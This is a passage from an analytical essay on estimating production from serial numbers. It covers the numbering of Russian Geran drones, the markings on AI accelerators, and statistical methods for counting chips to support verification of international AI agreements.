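Polonska warned against extending the trend beyond July 2025, because a shortage of parts such as antennas or warheads could halt the growth. Launches did level off, and Anokhin's figures for October to December average about 3,200 strike drones a month across all series, fewer than the estimate for July.

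### Changes to the numbering in 2025 and 2026

There is no sign that Alabuga gave up consecutive numbering in the Ы series before July 2025, and it is unclear what happened to the series after that. New series appeared alongside it. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Intercepts New Russian Shahed Drones* that in January 2025 Ukraine shot down a drone from the Ъ series, whose numbers had already passed 200. An upgraded drone that appeared to come from Iran was numbered MS001, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance*.

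In August 2026 Beskrestnov published images of a Geran-2 with an unusual marking (Lenta.ru, *Россия применила «Герань» с необычной маркировкой*, 2026). One unusual marking is weak evidence of a new numbering system, since it could just as easily identify a special version of the drone.

Changes to the drones themselves have probably done more to make the Ы series less useful. In 2026 Russia introduced two jet-powered models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and reorganised its production lines around them, according to CSIS. By August it was making about 3,000 jet drones a month, more than its Geran-2 output, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in УНН's *Производство реактивных «шахедов» в рф превысило выпуск обычных «Гераней-2»* (2026). Even a complete record of Ы numbers would now cover less than half of production, and analysts have to work out each new model's numbering from scratch.

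The jet drones still have readable dates. In September 2026 Beskrestnov published photographs of recent dates on their wreckage and pointed out that these were the dates of individual parts, so the drones themselves were newer (24 Канал's *Показательные цифры на реактивных "Шахедах"* (2026)). Such dates help measure the lag but cannot give a total.

Long War Journal published its estimate from Ы421 in 2023, and Alabuga kept using the series for at least another 20 months. Its managers may not have noticed, or may have found the numbers too convenient to give up. They may also have seen little reason to hide their output, since Shagivaleev boasted about it on television. A country at war can even gain if the enemy overestimates its drone supply, so analysts should take seriously the possibility that some numbers were skipped.

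## What markings an AI chip carries

Each Geran-2 appears to have one serial number, but an AI accelerator has several sets of markings, which different companies add at different stages. These are microscopic lettering on the silicon, text on the outside of the package, stickers on a board, and numbers that software can read.

Only some of these markings can help an analyst count chips. A chip factory prints circuits onto a wafer by shining light through patterned plates called masks, and it uses the same mask design for every wafer of a given product. Any lettering in the masks is therefore identical on every die, and an analyst who reads it on a thousand dies learns no more about output than from reading it on one. Lot codes, wafer codes, positions on the wafer and serial numbers vary, because makers assign them separately to each lot, wafer, die or board.

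| Marking | Who assigns it | What it encodes | In sequence? | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering from the masks | Chip designer | Design and revision | No, identical on every die | Open the package and use a microscope |
| Fused identifier | Chip manufacturer | On some Nvidia chips, the factory, lot, wafer and position | Order of lot codes unclear | Software |
| Text on the package | Packaging company | On some Nvidia chips, the packager, country, week, revision, lot and product | Dates only, as far as outsiders know | By eye, after removing the heat sink |
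| Memory-stack markings | Memory maker | Unclear | Unclear | Usually by opening the package |
| Board serial number | Board assembler | Assembler, week, year and a running count | Yes on one Nvidia module, probably on accelerators | Sticker, barcode or software |
| Server serial number | Server maker | At one maker, the plant, product, year, week and a running count | Yes, at that maker | Label |

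No public document appears to explain all the markings on a current accelerator. The best evidence comes from Nvidia's documents for related products, such as laptop graphics processors (GPUs), car processors and small computer modules. Nvidia's accelerators are also GPUs, so they may well follow similar conventions.

### Lettering from the masks

Chip designers commonly put the design's name and revision in the masks. To read this lettering, a laboratory has to take the package apart, which usually destroys the chip, and put the die under a microscope.

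The same information is often available in an easier way. Nvidia's *N18P-G61-MP2 and N18P-G62 GPUs* (2019), a notice to laptop makers, gives the two products' part numbers as TU117-753-A1 and TU117-775-A1. TU117 is the name of the die's design, and A1 is its revision, which the packager also prints on the package. On Nvidia's car processors, software can read the revision. Nvidia's *NvSys Structure Changes*, a page for developers, lists revision codes such as A01, A02 and A03.

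A die's revision gives a rough idea of its age. A factory cannot make an A2 die before revision A2 exists, but it may use that revision for years.

The design name also does not always identify the finished product. The two laptop GPUs evidently contain the same die, despite their different names. The same is true of two of the three products in an earlier notice, Nvidia's *N18E-G3, N18E-G2, & N18E-G1 GPUs* (2018). Among AI chips, Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT share a compute die and differ in their memory, according to Epoch AI.

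Mask lettering identifies the mask used to make a chip rather than the individual chip, just as the mould number on a German tyre identified the mould. Analysts could estimate a factory's capacity from mould numbers, but they cannot do so from mask lettering, because a chip factory can print thousands of wafers with one set of masks.

### The fused identifier

The manufacturer gives each die its own number using fuses, which are tiny links in the circuit that it can permanently alter. Each fuse stores one bit, which software can read later.

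The clearest public description concerns Tegra, Nvidia's family of processors for tablets, cars and robots. U-Boot, a program that starts a device before its operating system loads, includes Nvidia code that builds a 64-bit identifier for several Tegra chips. The code supplies the chip type and reads the other fields from fuses.

| Field | Bits | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 | 16 |
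| Vendor | 4 | 16 |
| Factory | 6 | 64 |
| Lot code (five characters, each a digit or letter) | 26 | 60,466,176 |
| Wafer | 6 | 64 |
| X position on the wafer | 9 | 512 |
| Y position on the wafer | 9 | 512 |

Each die has a unique identifier, but the identifiers do not number the dies consecutively. Those of neighboring dies in the X direction on a wafer differ by 512. Those of dies in the same position on consecutively numbered wafers differ by 262,144. If the lot codes are consecutive and the position and wafer number are the same, the difference is 16,777,216, even though a lot contains at most tens of thousands of dies. Putting whole identifiers into the German tank formula would therefore give a meaningless total.

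An analyst would first have to separate the fields. Wafer numbers and positions repeat from lot to lot, so only the lot code could be a running count, and it would count lots, not dies. The U-Boot code does not show the order in which the factory issues lot codes. A factory might number its lots consecutively, use one series for all its customers, or reserve blocks of codes for particular products.

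Nvidia's Linux driver for reading Tegra fuses confirms that separate fuses hold the vendor, factory, lot, wafer and coordinates. When the device starts, the driver feeds these values into Linux's random-number generator to help give each device a different starting point. It does this for chips from the Tegra30 to the Tegra241, the design behind Nvidia's Grace server processor.

Outsiders may still have trouble reading the fuses. On the Tegra241, the driver lets ordinary programs access only the first 12 bytes of the fuse area. On the Tegra210, the U-Boot code is missing an instruction, so it always returns zero instead of the identifier.

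Nvidia's newer Orin and Thor chips, for cars and robots, reveal less. They have a 512-bit identifier, but the function that reads it returns a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the original but hard to reverse. The hashes of two neighbouring dies would look unrelated, so an outsider could tell the chips apart without learning that they came from the same wafer. Someone who knew the hashing method and the original format might be able to try every possible lot, wafer and position until one matched, but Nvidia's developer pages describe neither.

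Access to the hash also depends on how the builder configured the system. Nvidia's *System ECID Information* tells developers to check that the "can_read_ecid_hash" setting is on before trying to read the identifier.

Data-centre accelerators very probably have fused identifiers too, because their makers need to trace faulty dies. It is unclear whether these identifiers include lot and wafer codes that an outsider could read. An accelerator with two processor dies, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, would presumably have two identifiers, so an analyst would have to avoid counting it twice.

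### Industry standards for tracing chips

SEMI, the trade association for companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, publishes several standards for this kind of tracing. Its T19 standard, which it reapproved in June 2023, covers marking devices, from bare dies to finished packages, with a unique identification code. The code can come with information about how the device was made.

T23 is a newer standard for tracing each device through manufacturing, testing and assembly to its use in a finished system. SEMI announced it in *Smart and Efficient Supply Chain Integration*. According to SEMI's summary of the standard, when a chip fails, its buyer and maker can use its identifier to exchange data about that chip. German factories marked tank parts for the same reason.

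SEMI's summaries of the two standards call for unique codes, not consecutive ones, so a chipmaker could follow both with numbers in random order.

The records that explain the codes may be spread across several companies. In an article on the draft of T23, SEMI describes a chip designer that owns no factories and finds a fault in a finished package. The designer uses the identifiers to request reports from the factories that made the dies and from the company that packaged them. The factories send their reports directly to the designer, because the packager may know little about what each die does and the designer may not want it to learn more.

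Tracing a mark back to a wafer requires record-keeping. Semiconductor Digest's *Mapping and Traceability Minimize Recall Costs* says a laser can mark each device on the back of the wafer, or after a machine has moved it to a strip for packaging. A four-character code allows 1,679,616 different marks per wafer, far more than necessary. But if the laser marks the devices on the strip, the code doesn't show where on the wafer each one came from. A proposed SEMI standard would have machines report the old and new position of every device they move, so that a database could link the two.

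An outsider who reads such a code from an accelerator may therefore be unable to interpret it without its makers' databases. The London analysts had no such databases either, but the German codes were simple enough to solve from the markings themselves.

### Text on the package

The outside of the package is easier to read, once someone has removed the heat sink. In its 2018 and 2019 notices, Nvidia explains each line of text on the laptop GPUs they cover. The first line has the company's name and the fourth has the part number. A fifth line marks engineering samples and is blank on chips for sale.

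The second line begins with a letter for the packaging company, such as A for ASE, S for SPIL or T for TSMC. It continues with the country, a date code and the die revision. The date code gives the year and week of packaging, so 1950 means week 50 of 2019.

The country on the package is where the packager assembled it, which may not be where the factory made the die. Nvidia's key lists Taiwan for ASE, SPIL and TSMC, and Korea for two plants owned by another packager, Amkor. A die made in Taiwan would therefore have "Korea" on its package if one of these Amkor plants had packaged it.

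The third line has a nine-character lot number shared by every package in the same packaging lot. It may differ from the lot code in the die's fuses because the packager can regroup dies. Nvidia does not explain the numbering scheme.

The package text is therefore much like the identification number on an American tyre, since both give a plant and a week but no serial number. The lot numbers would provide a running count only if they followed a sequence.

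Nvidia marked both notices confidential and prepared them for customers under non-disclosure agreements, but copies are on its public website. Similar guides to the text on its accelerators may well exist without being public.

### Markings on the memory

Laptop GPUs use separate memory chips. Nvidia's 2019 notice requires laptop makers to use Samsung or Micron memory "with a date code restriction", so the date codes must be legible and reliable enough for a customer to sort chips by age.

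The high-bandwidth memory in an accelerator is harder to examine because it sits inside the package, next to the processor. The memory maker assigns any markings on the stack, and a laboratory normally has to open the package to see them. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights found an older generation of high-bandwidth memory in several Ascend 910C accelerators. It lists the parts' suppliers but no lot or serial numbers.

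### Board serial numbers

The serial number on the circuit board is the marking most like the numbers on a tank. Nvidia (2022) explains the serial number's 13 digits in a marking specification for the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer module for robots and other devices. The first three digits identify the company that assembled the module. The next four give the week and year it was built, and the last six are a number that goes up by one with each assembly built that week.

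Nvidia does not make clear whether the count resets to 1 each week, or whether other models from the same plant share it. An analyst would also have to watch for separate series from different assemblers. One of the related notices Nvidia lists concerns a second assembler for the Jetson family, a Foxconn plant in Taoyuan, Taiwan.

The sticker on the module also has a barcode and the country where the assembler built the board. According to Nvidia's Jetson developer guide, a memory chip on the module stores the same number as the sticker. Anyone who can run software on the module can compare the two.

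Nvidia has published instructions for finding the serial number of a data-centre GPU but has not explained the number's format. The instructions (Nvidia, 2023) cover the A100 and H100 accelerators and their Chinese-market versions, the A800 and H800. Every GPU has a sticker with the number and a barcode. Nvidia's standard nvidia-smi program displays the same number, and many servers also report it through a management controller, a small separate computer that administrators can reach over a network. The owner of a data centre could therefore list the serial numbers of thousands of GPUs without opening any servers.

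The guide contains six different sample numbers, all with 13 digits. The table splits them according to the Jetson format.

| Serial number | Assembler | Week and year | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1565019031035 | 156 | Week 50, 2019 | 031035 |
| 1560220011008 | 156 | Week 2, 2020 | 011008 |
| 1560220012233 | 156 | Week 2, 2020 | 012233 |
| 1334520030199 | 133 | Week 45, 2020 | 030199 |
| 0002622210000 | 000 | Week 26, 2022 | 210000 |
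| 0321719078904 | 032 | Week 17, 2019 | 078904 |

The first five fit well. Four random digits would give a valid week and a year from 2019 to 2022 only about one time in fifty, so five numbers are very unlikely to do so by accident. The fifth, from an H100, gives the week beginning 27 June 2022 and appears in software output dated 25 August 2022.

The sixth number does not fit, because the same output gives the GPU's production date as April 2021. The guide also shows this number for both a GPU and the larger board that holds several GPUs, so it is probably a placeholder. The H100's number is also a little suspicious, because its assembler code is 000 and its count ends in four zeros. It may belong to an early test unit.

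Nvidia's GPUs therefore probably use the Jetson format, or did until 2022. However, the samples cannot show whether the last six digits rise by one for each board. Serial numbers from known accelerators that one assembler made in the same week would be a much better test.

### Servers and network cards

Server makers add their own serial numbers. *HOWTO CHECK PRODUCTION DATE VIA SERIAL NUMBER*, from the Taiwanese company MiTAC Computing, explains the 12-character format on its partly equipped servers. The characters give the plant, year, product and week, followed by a sequential production number from 0001 to 9999. A letter stands for the year, from K for 2020 to Q for 2026, just as the tyre maker Semperit used A to L for the months.

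With only four digits, the count must restart, perhaps every week or for each product. It also counts servers, not accelerators. MiTAC's motherboards have a separate format.

Nvidia prints a serial number and a network address on the network cards that connect servers. The address is either a MAC address or a GUID, depending on the type of network. No two cards should share a MAC address, and makers draw them from blocks that a central registry assigns. If a maker uses these addresses in order, they might form another series.

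Nvidia does not explain the serial numbers on these cards. In *MCX516A-CDAT issue*, a complaint on Nvidia's developer forum, the customer yong6 listed three cards numbered MT2208J28792, MT2208J28795 and MT2208J28797. All three had the date code 2208, for week 8 of 2022, which matches the four digits after "MT". The last five digits look like a running count.

The customer doubted the cards were genuine because the manufacturer's website did not recognise their serial numbers and one label was dated more than a year earlier than another. Nvidia replied on the forum by referring the customer to a sales contact, so it is unclear whether they were. If they were genuine, they probably came from one delivery, and three cards with serial numbers within a span of six are hardly more useful than one for estimating total production.

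The same cards had chips with date codes from weeks 19, 27 and 29 of 2020, and bare circuit boards from weeks 41 and 51 of that year. Some parts were therefore 14 to 21 months old when the assembler used them. Analysts dated German tanks from the dates on their components, but those components were often only a month or so older than the tank. The date on a single component could be a poor guide to when an AI server was built.

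### What teardown laboratories have found

Laboratories that take chips apart have mostly wanted to know who made them and how. They drew two of their best-known conclusions from dates and measurements, not serial numbers.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which US trade restrictions were supposed to prevent. Huawei then began selling a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a more advanced 5-nanometre processor called the Kirin 9006C. This led to speculation that SMIC's technology had advanced again. In January, Taipei Times (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken the laptop apart and found that TSMC had made the processor in Taiwan.

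TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* cites as evidence that a packager assembled the chip in week 35 of 2020, and that the die has the same layers of metal wiring and comes from the same manufacturing process as the Kirin 9000, an earlier Huawei processor. A package's date code provides this kind of assembly date. Each factory's process leaves its own pattern in the wiring layers, which a laboratory can see by cutting through the die and photographing the edge with an electron microscope.

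The date alone is strong evidence that TSMC made the processor. Week 35 fell in late August 2020, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* also gives the third quarter of that year. SMIC's less advanced 7-nanometre chips came to light only about two years later. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis dates its own report that SMIC was shipping them to around mid-2022. The processor had evidently spent more than three years in storage or transit, so a chip's appearance in a new product is weak evidence of when it was made.

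Measurements alone can identify a process when the maker is already known. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 for SemiAnalysis. They found that the smallest distance from one metal wire to the next was 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 nanometres in Intel's newest laptop processors, and described the process as SMIC's third version of its 7-nanometre technology. No lettering on the chip would have provided this information, which is the same for every chip made with the process.

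The origin of Huawei's Ascend accelerators was harder to settle. An early Tom's Hardware report drew on an outside analyst's description of the Ascend 910B's die, which was larger than the original Ascend 910's and appeared to have different processing cores. Tom's Hardware also reported that SMIC was believed to have made the die. But any factory with a suitable process could make a redesigned die, so its layout is weak evidence of who made it.

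Later teardowns indicated that TSMC had made dies for Ascend processors. TechInsights analysed the Ascend 910B's package and die in 2024, and TechInsights (2025) announced that it had finished its first analyses of the newer 910C, which only subscribers can read. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had concluded that TSMC made the processor dies in several 910C samples. Neither public account specifies which marking or measurement identified TSMC. A plausible guess is a match in the wiring layers, as with the laptop chip.

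A commenter on the technology site TechPowerUp quotes a stronger statement from SemiAnalysis, that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, all of which contained TSMC dies. The quotation doesn't include the number of chips. If ten chips were examined, chosen at random, up to about a quarter of all 910Bs and 910Cs could have contained dies from another factory, at the 95% confidence level. The examined chips may also have come from only a few deliveries.

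All these findings concern where and when a factory made particular chips, not how many it made. The same SemiAnalysis passage includes a figure related to quantity, about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers that Huawei reportedly obtained through another company, Sophgo. But no laboratory could have read that purchase figure from the chips.

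## What a sample of AI chips could show about total output

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of AI chip output from serial numbers, and searches of the web and research preprints found none. Analysts mainly use financial data instead. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by that model's estimated price. Huawei discloses too little for this, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures.

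Revenue shows how many chips a company has sold, which can differ from how many it has made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200 accelerators at the end of 2025. Serial numbers could be used to count production directly. How well this would work depends on whether the numbers run in order, as the three calculations below illustrate with invented figures. The calculations assume the chipmaker has not arranged its numbers to mislead.

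### If every accelerator has a number in sequence

Imagine that a chipmaker numbers its accelerators in one unbroken series from 1. An analyst records 30 of them, and the highest number is 412,000. The standard formula, which Clark and colleagues derive for consecutive numbering, gives

412,000 × (1 + 1/30) − 1 ≈ 426,000

The 95% upper limit is 412,000 × 20^(1/30), or about 455,000. So 30 accelerators are enough for a typical error of about 3%.

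However, this estimate covers production only up to the newest accelerators that could have been in the sample. If accelerators take at least four months to reach a place where the analyst can read them, and the factory makes 40,000 a month, the estimate misses 160,000. The true total would be about 586,000, so the estimate would be 27% too low. Recording 3,000 accelerators instead of 30 would almost eliminate the sampling error, but the same 160,000 would still be missing.

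A lag of four months is plausible, especially for numbers on the die. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its processor die is completed, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. The buyer then has to install it. Numbers on the circuit board should lag less, because the assembler adds them later.

Date codes would let the analyst correct for most of this. They show the recent rate of production, which the analyst can extend to the present, as Gill and Spirling did with the diplomatic cables. Even if output were doubling every year, extending the latest monthly rate would account for nearly 90% of the missing accelerators and leave the total about 3% too low. The correction would be much less accurate after a sudden change in output, such as when a new factory opens.

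Nvidia's boards probably have several series of serial numbers rather than one long one. If they follow the format of its Jetson modules, the count may restart every week. At 40,000 a month, 426,000 accelerators would fall into about 46 weekly series. If one accelerator from a week is numbered m, the assembler built an estimated 2m − 1 that week, with a typical error of 58%. These errors largely cancel across weeks, so one accelerator from each of the 46 weeks would give a total with a typical error of 8% or 9%. But a random sample would need about 200 accelerators to include one from every week, and more if several assemblers each had their own series.

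### If only the lots are in sequence

On some Nvidia chips, the fused identifier includes a lot code. If the factory issued these codes in order, an analyst could estimate the number of lots, but would still have to work out how many good dies each lot produced. A lot of 25 wafers with room for 60 large dies on each wafer has 1,500 dies. The number that work depends on the yield:

40% yield: 1,500 × 0.4 = 600 good dies

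80% yield: 1,500 × 0.8 = 1,200 good dies

An estimate of 500 lots could therefore mean 300,000 good dies or 600,000. A 3% sampling error in the number of lots is small by comparison.

Real yields are at least this uncertain. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50–85% for advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies. Wccftech's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units Of Its Ascend 910 Series* reports that an analyst at the bank Mizuho put SMIC's yield on Huawei's Ascend chips at about 30%. At that yield, a lot would contain only 450 good dies.

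The designer also has some choice about which dies count as good. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's Ascend 910B had fewer active processing cores than the original 910, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC. A designer that sells dies with some cores switched off can use dies it would otherwise throw away.

Inspectors might narrow the range of possible yields by reading the identifiers of every accelerator in a large data centre. If most of a lot had gone to that customer, the number of dies from the lot found there would set a minimum for its yield.

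A second problem is that a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, may number all its customers' lots in one series. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI accelerators together used about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. If TSMC used a single series, an analyst who attributed every lot to those four would overestimate their lots about tenfold.

An analyst could get around this by counting pairs of dies that share a lot, which doesn't depend on the order of the codes. If the analyst draws 300 dies at random from 500 lots of equal size, about 90 pairs will share a lot. With 1,000 lots, only about 45 would. The number of pairs therefore indicates how many lots the designer has used, with a typical error of about 10%, and other customers' lots do not affect it. But dies from the same lot probably tend to travel together, which would produce too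 many pairs and make the estimate too low. The analyst would still need to know the yield.

### If the numbers are only unique

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called mark-recapture, also works for chips, except that chips are identified by recording their serial numbers instead of marking them.

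For example, there are a million chips, and inspectors record the numbers of 10,000. They later record a second, independent sample of 10,000. The first sample was 1% of the total, so about 1% of the second sample, or 100 chips, should already be on the list. Inspectors who did not know the total would calculate

10,000 × 10,000 / 100 = 1,000,000

Chance would typically make the overlap about 10 chips larger or smaller, which would put the estimate off by about 10%. An overlap of 80 would give an estimate of 1.25 million, and an overlap of 120 would give about 830,000. Halving the error would require doubling the size of both samples.

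Recapture requires far more chips than a method that uses sequential numbers. To match the 3% error from 30 sequentially numbered accelerators, inspectors would need two samples of about 30,000 chips each. That would be a lot of work, but inspections on this scale have a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors examine roughly 140,000 items a year.

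The advantage is that the numbers can be in any order. Even the scrambled identifiers on Nvidia's newer car chips would work, as long as each chip always returned the same identifier.

A registry could replace the first sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals to give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. If inspectors found 1,000 chips without using the registry to locate them, and 50 were missing from the registry, then about 5% of the chips the inspectors could reach would be undeclared. If all 1,000 were registered, the undeclared share of those chips would probably be below 0.3%.

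But recapture estimates only the number of chips that can be sampled. If 400,000 of the million chips are in a closed warehouse, both samples come from the other 600,000, and the estimate will be about 600,000. Recapture would also miss Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s until they left storage. An estimate from sequential numbers would include most of them if customers already had some chips with later numbers.

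Recapture also underestimates the total when both samples favour the same chips. If half of the million chips are three times as likely as the other half to be in each sample, perhaps because they are in large data centres, the expected overlap rises from 100 to 125 and the estimate falls to 800,000. Making just one of the samples uniform avoids this, so inspectors could combine a carefully randomised sample with a more haphazard one.

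### Where a sample would come from

The resale market is probably the easiest place for an outsider to find serial numbers. Owners are more likely to sell old accelerators than new ones, so the sample would include too few high numbers, and that gap distorts an estimate of total output more than any other.

A sample of resold accelerators would also miss many of the largest buyers' accelerators if those companies rarely resell them. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Missing their accelerators would have little effect on an estimate from sequential serial numbers if their numbers were mixed in with other customers', but a recapture estimate could miss half the total.

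Seized accelerators are likely to be newer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that smugglers have a reason to choose the most powerful models. Smuggled accelerators are also plentiful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a more powerful accelerator counts as more than one.

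Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, but many had presumably reached China before anyone noticed, so prosecutors may have invoices and shipping records instead of the chips. If those records list serial numbers, they would work just as well, since most of the wartime tank serial numbers also came from documents.

A few large cases dominate seizures. After reports of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. A thousand accelerators from one shipment might be little more useful for estimating total output than a single accelerator, as with tanks from a single delivery.

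Data-centre inspections would supply the largest samples, but a data centre may have bought most of its accelerators in a few deliveries. Reading the serial numbers of a few accelerators at each of many sites, including the newest, would therefore give a better estimate than reading those of every accelerator at one site.

An attempt to count Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators shows how hard it is to extrapolate from a few sites. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two data-centre sites had about a million of them at the end of 2025. It then assumed what share of the total those sites held and published an estimate of 2.5 million for the total. A few weeks later Amazon disclosed that the total was just over 1.4 million. The two sites therefore had about 70% of all Trainium2s, not the 40% implied by the estimate.

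Inspectors who read every serial number at those two sites would have known exactly how many chips were there, but they would have been just as uncertain about how many chips were elsewhere. If the numbers had been sequential, the inspectors could have used them to remove much of that uncertainty.

Huawei's accelerators would be the hardest to sample. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in 2025 that most or all of them would go to companies in China, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Without inspections, foreign analysts would depend on whatever chips they could buy in China, and teardown laboratories seem to have examined only a few.

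### Dies that have not become accelerators

Huawei's accelerators also show that even an accurate count of dies can lead to a wrong estimate of accelerator output, because some models use more dies than others. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. An Ascend 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two.

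They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If about 50,000 of the 2024 units were 910Cs, the finished accelerators contained about two million dies. Packaging failures would have used up more, perhaps half a million if one package in five failed, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. That still leaves about 400,000 of the TSMC dies, and SMIC was also making Ascend dies.

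An analyst who counted every die correctly but assumed that each was already in an accelerator would therefore have repeated the V-1 error. This time the part in short supply was high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues put China's supply of foreign memory at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. They calculate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 with unlimited memory, instead of 805,000. They forecast that it will make about 300,000 in 2026 with the memory available, and that it would make more than five million without the shortage.

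Counting memory stacks would not have solved the problem, because Huawei found a way around the shortage. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, five times the earlier forecast. Half of them are a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. Most of the others use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made stacks.

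To count finished accelerators, then, an analyst should use a number that someone assigns to the finished product, such as a board serial number.

Die numbers would still be useful to an agreement that limited future computing power, because a state can turn stored dies into accelerators later. With separate estimates for dies and accelerators, an analyst could roughly estimate the stock of unused dies by subtracting the number used in accelerators from the number made. For example, if the estimates were two million dies made and 1.6 million used, each with a 5% error, the estimated stock of 400,000 would have a typical error of about 130,000.

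Even a company's own figures can count dies rather than accelerators. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. According to Epoch AI, he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so the number of accelerators was three million.

### How good the existing estimates are

Serial numbers would be most valuable where other methods give poor estimates, as they do for Huawei. The Commerce Department official gave the lowest estimate of its 2025 output, putting its capacity at no more than 200,000 Ascends. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, which implies a highest estimate of about 400,000. Yet the research firm Bernstein and the Mizuho analyst both estimated around 700,000.

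| Source of estimate | Huawei Ascends in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, in Wccftech | at most 200,000 |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 700,000 |
| Mizuho, in Wccftech | more than 700,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. The figures may partly differ because they count different things, since Epoch AI suggests the government figure might cover only chips made entirely in China. The three highest figures are close together, but Epoch AI based its estimate for the 910C mainly on SemiAnalysis, so its agreement with Patel and colleagues is not independent confirmation.

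At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough Ascend chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). This does not establish Huawei's total output, because demand could exceed supply at almost any level of output.

Broader estimates for China also have wide ranges. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts China's AI chip output at 1% to 4% of US production in 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips it rents abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on the computing power Chinese AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. This agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

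The estimates for Nvidia are much better. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026. The underlying model can be checked against Huang's figures for sales outside China up to October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million accelerators of the older Hopper generation against Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwells against his 3 million. As with the figure of 246 tanks a month, the total looks more accurate than its parts. The model was about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, but only 2% too low for the two together.

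Serial numbers would add little to what outsiders know about Nvidia's total output. For Huawei, even an estimate with an error of 30% could rule out a total of either 200,000 or 800,000, but foreign analysts do not have the sample needed to make one.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, would be a good test of the method. According to Epoch AI, the company's annual report gives the exact number of chips it produced in 2025, 127,673 across all products. If Cambricon numbers its products in order, an analyst could compare a serial-number estimate with this total, much as Goodman did with the university's furniture.

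### How accurate an agreement would need the estimate to be

People who discuss possible deals between the United States and China disagree about whether either side could estimate the other's stock of AI chips to within 5%. Optimists think intelligence agencies probably could, partly because they expect states to start hiding chips only late, so ordinary business records will exist. Sceptics point to the spread in estimates of Huawei's output and doubt that intelligence agencies can do much better than independent researchers. They add that each government might reasonably distrust records from the other's chipmakers.

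The public evidence supports optimism about estimating Nvidia's total output and scepticism about estimating Huawei's. Even with good records, it is hard to get within 5% of the true figure. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had inflated its estimate of the world's total computing power by about 5%.

Whether missing 5% is acceptable depends on the deal. If each side agreed to destroy 90% of its chips but 5% of one side's chips were uncounted, that side would keep the uncounted 5% plus a tenth of the other 95%. It would have 14.5% of its original stock instead of the intended 10%. If the estimate missed 27%, as in the first calculation, that side would keep more than a third.

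Rules against secret AI projects would need far greater accuracy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. A 5% error in estimating Nvidia's 2025 output would be 225,000 accelerators, enough for 45 such sites. For Huawei's expected 2026 output, it would be 75,000, enough for 15 sites.

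*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion. Inspectors looking for a violation of that size would do better to check individual chips than to estimate the total. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved, they would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. If the total were instead the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, they would have to examine only about 470 to 4,700.

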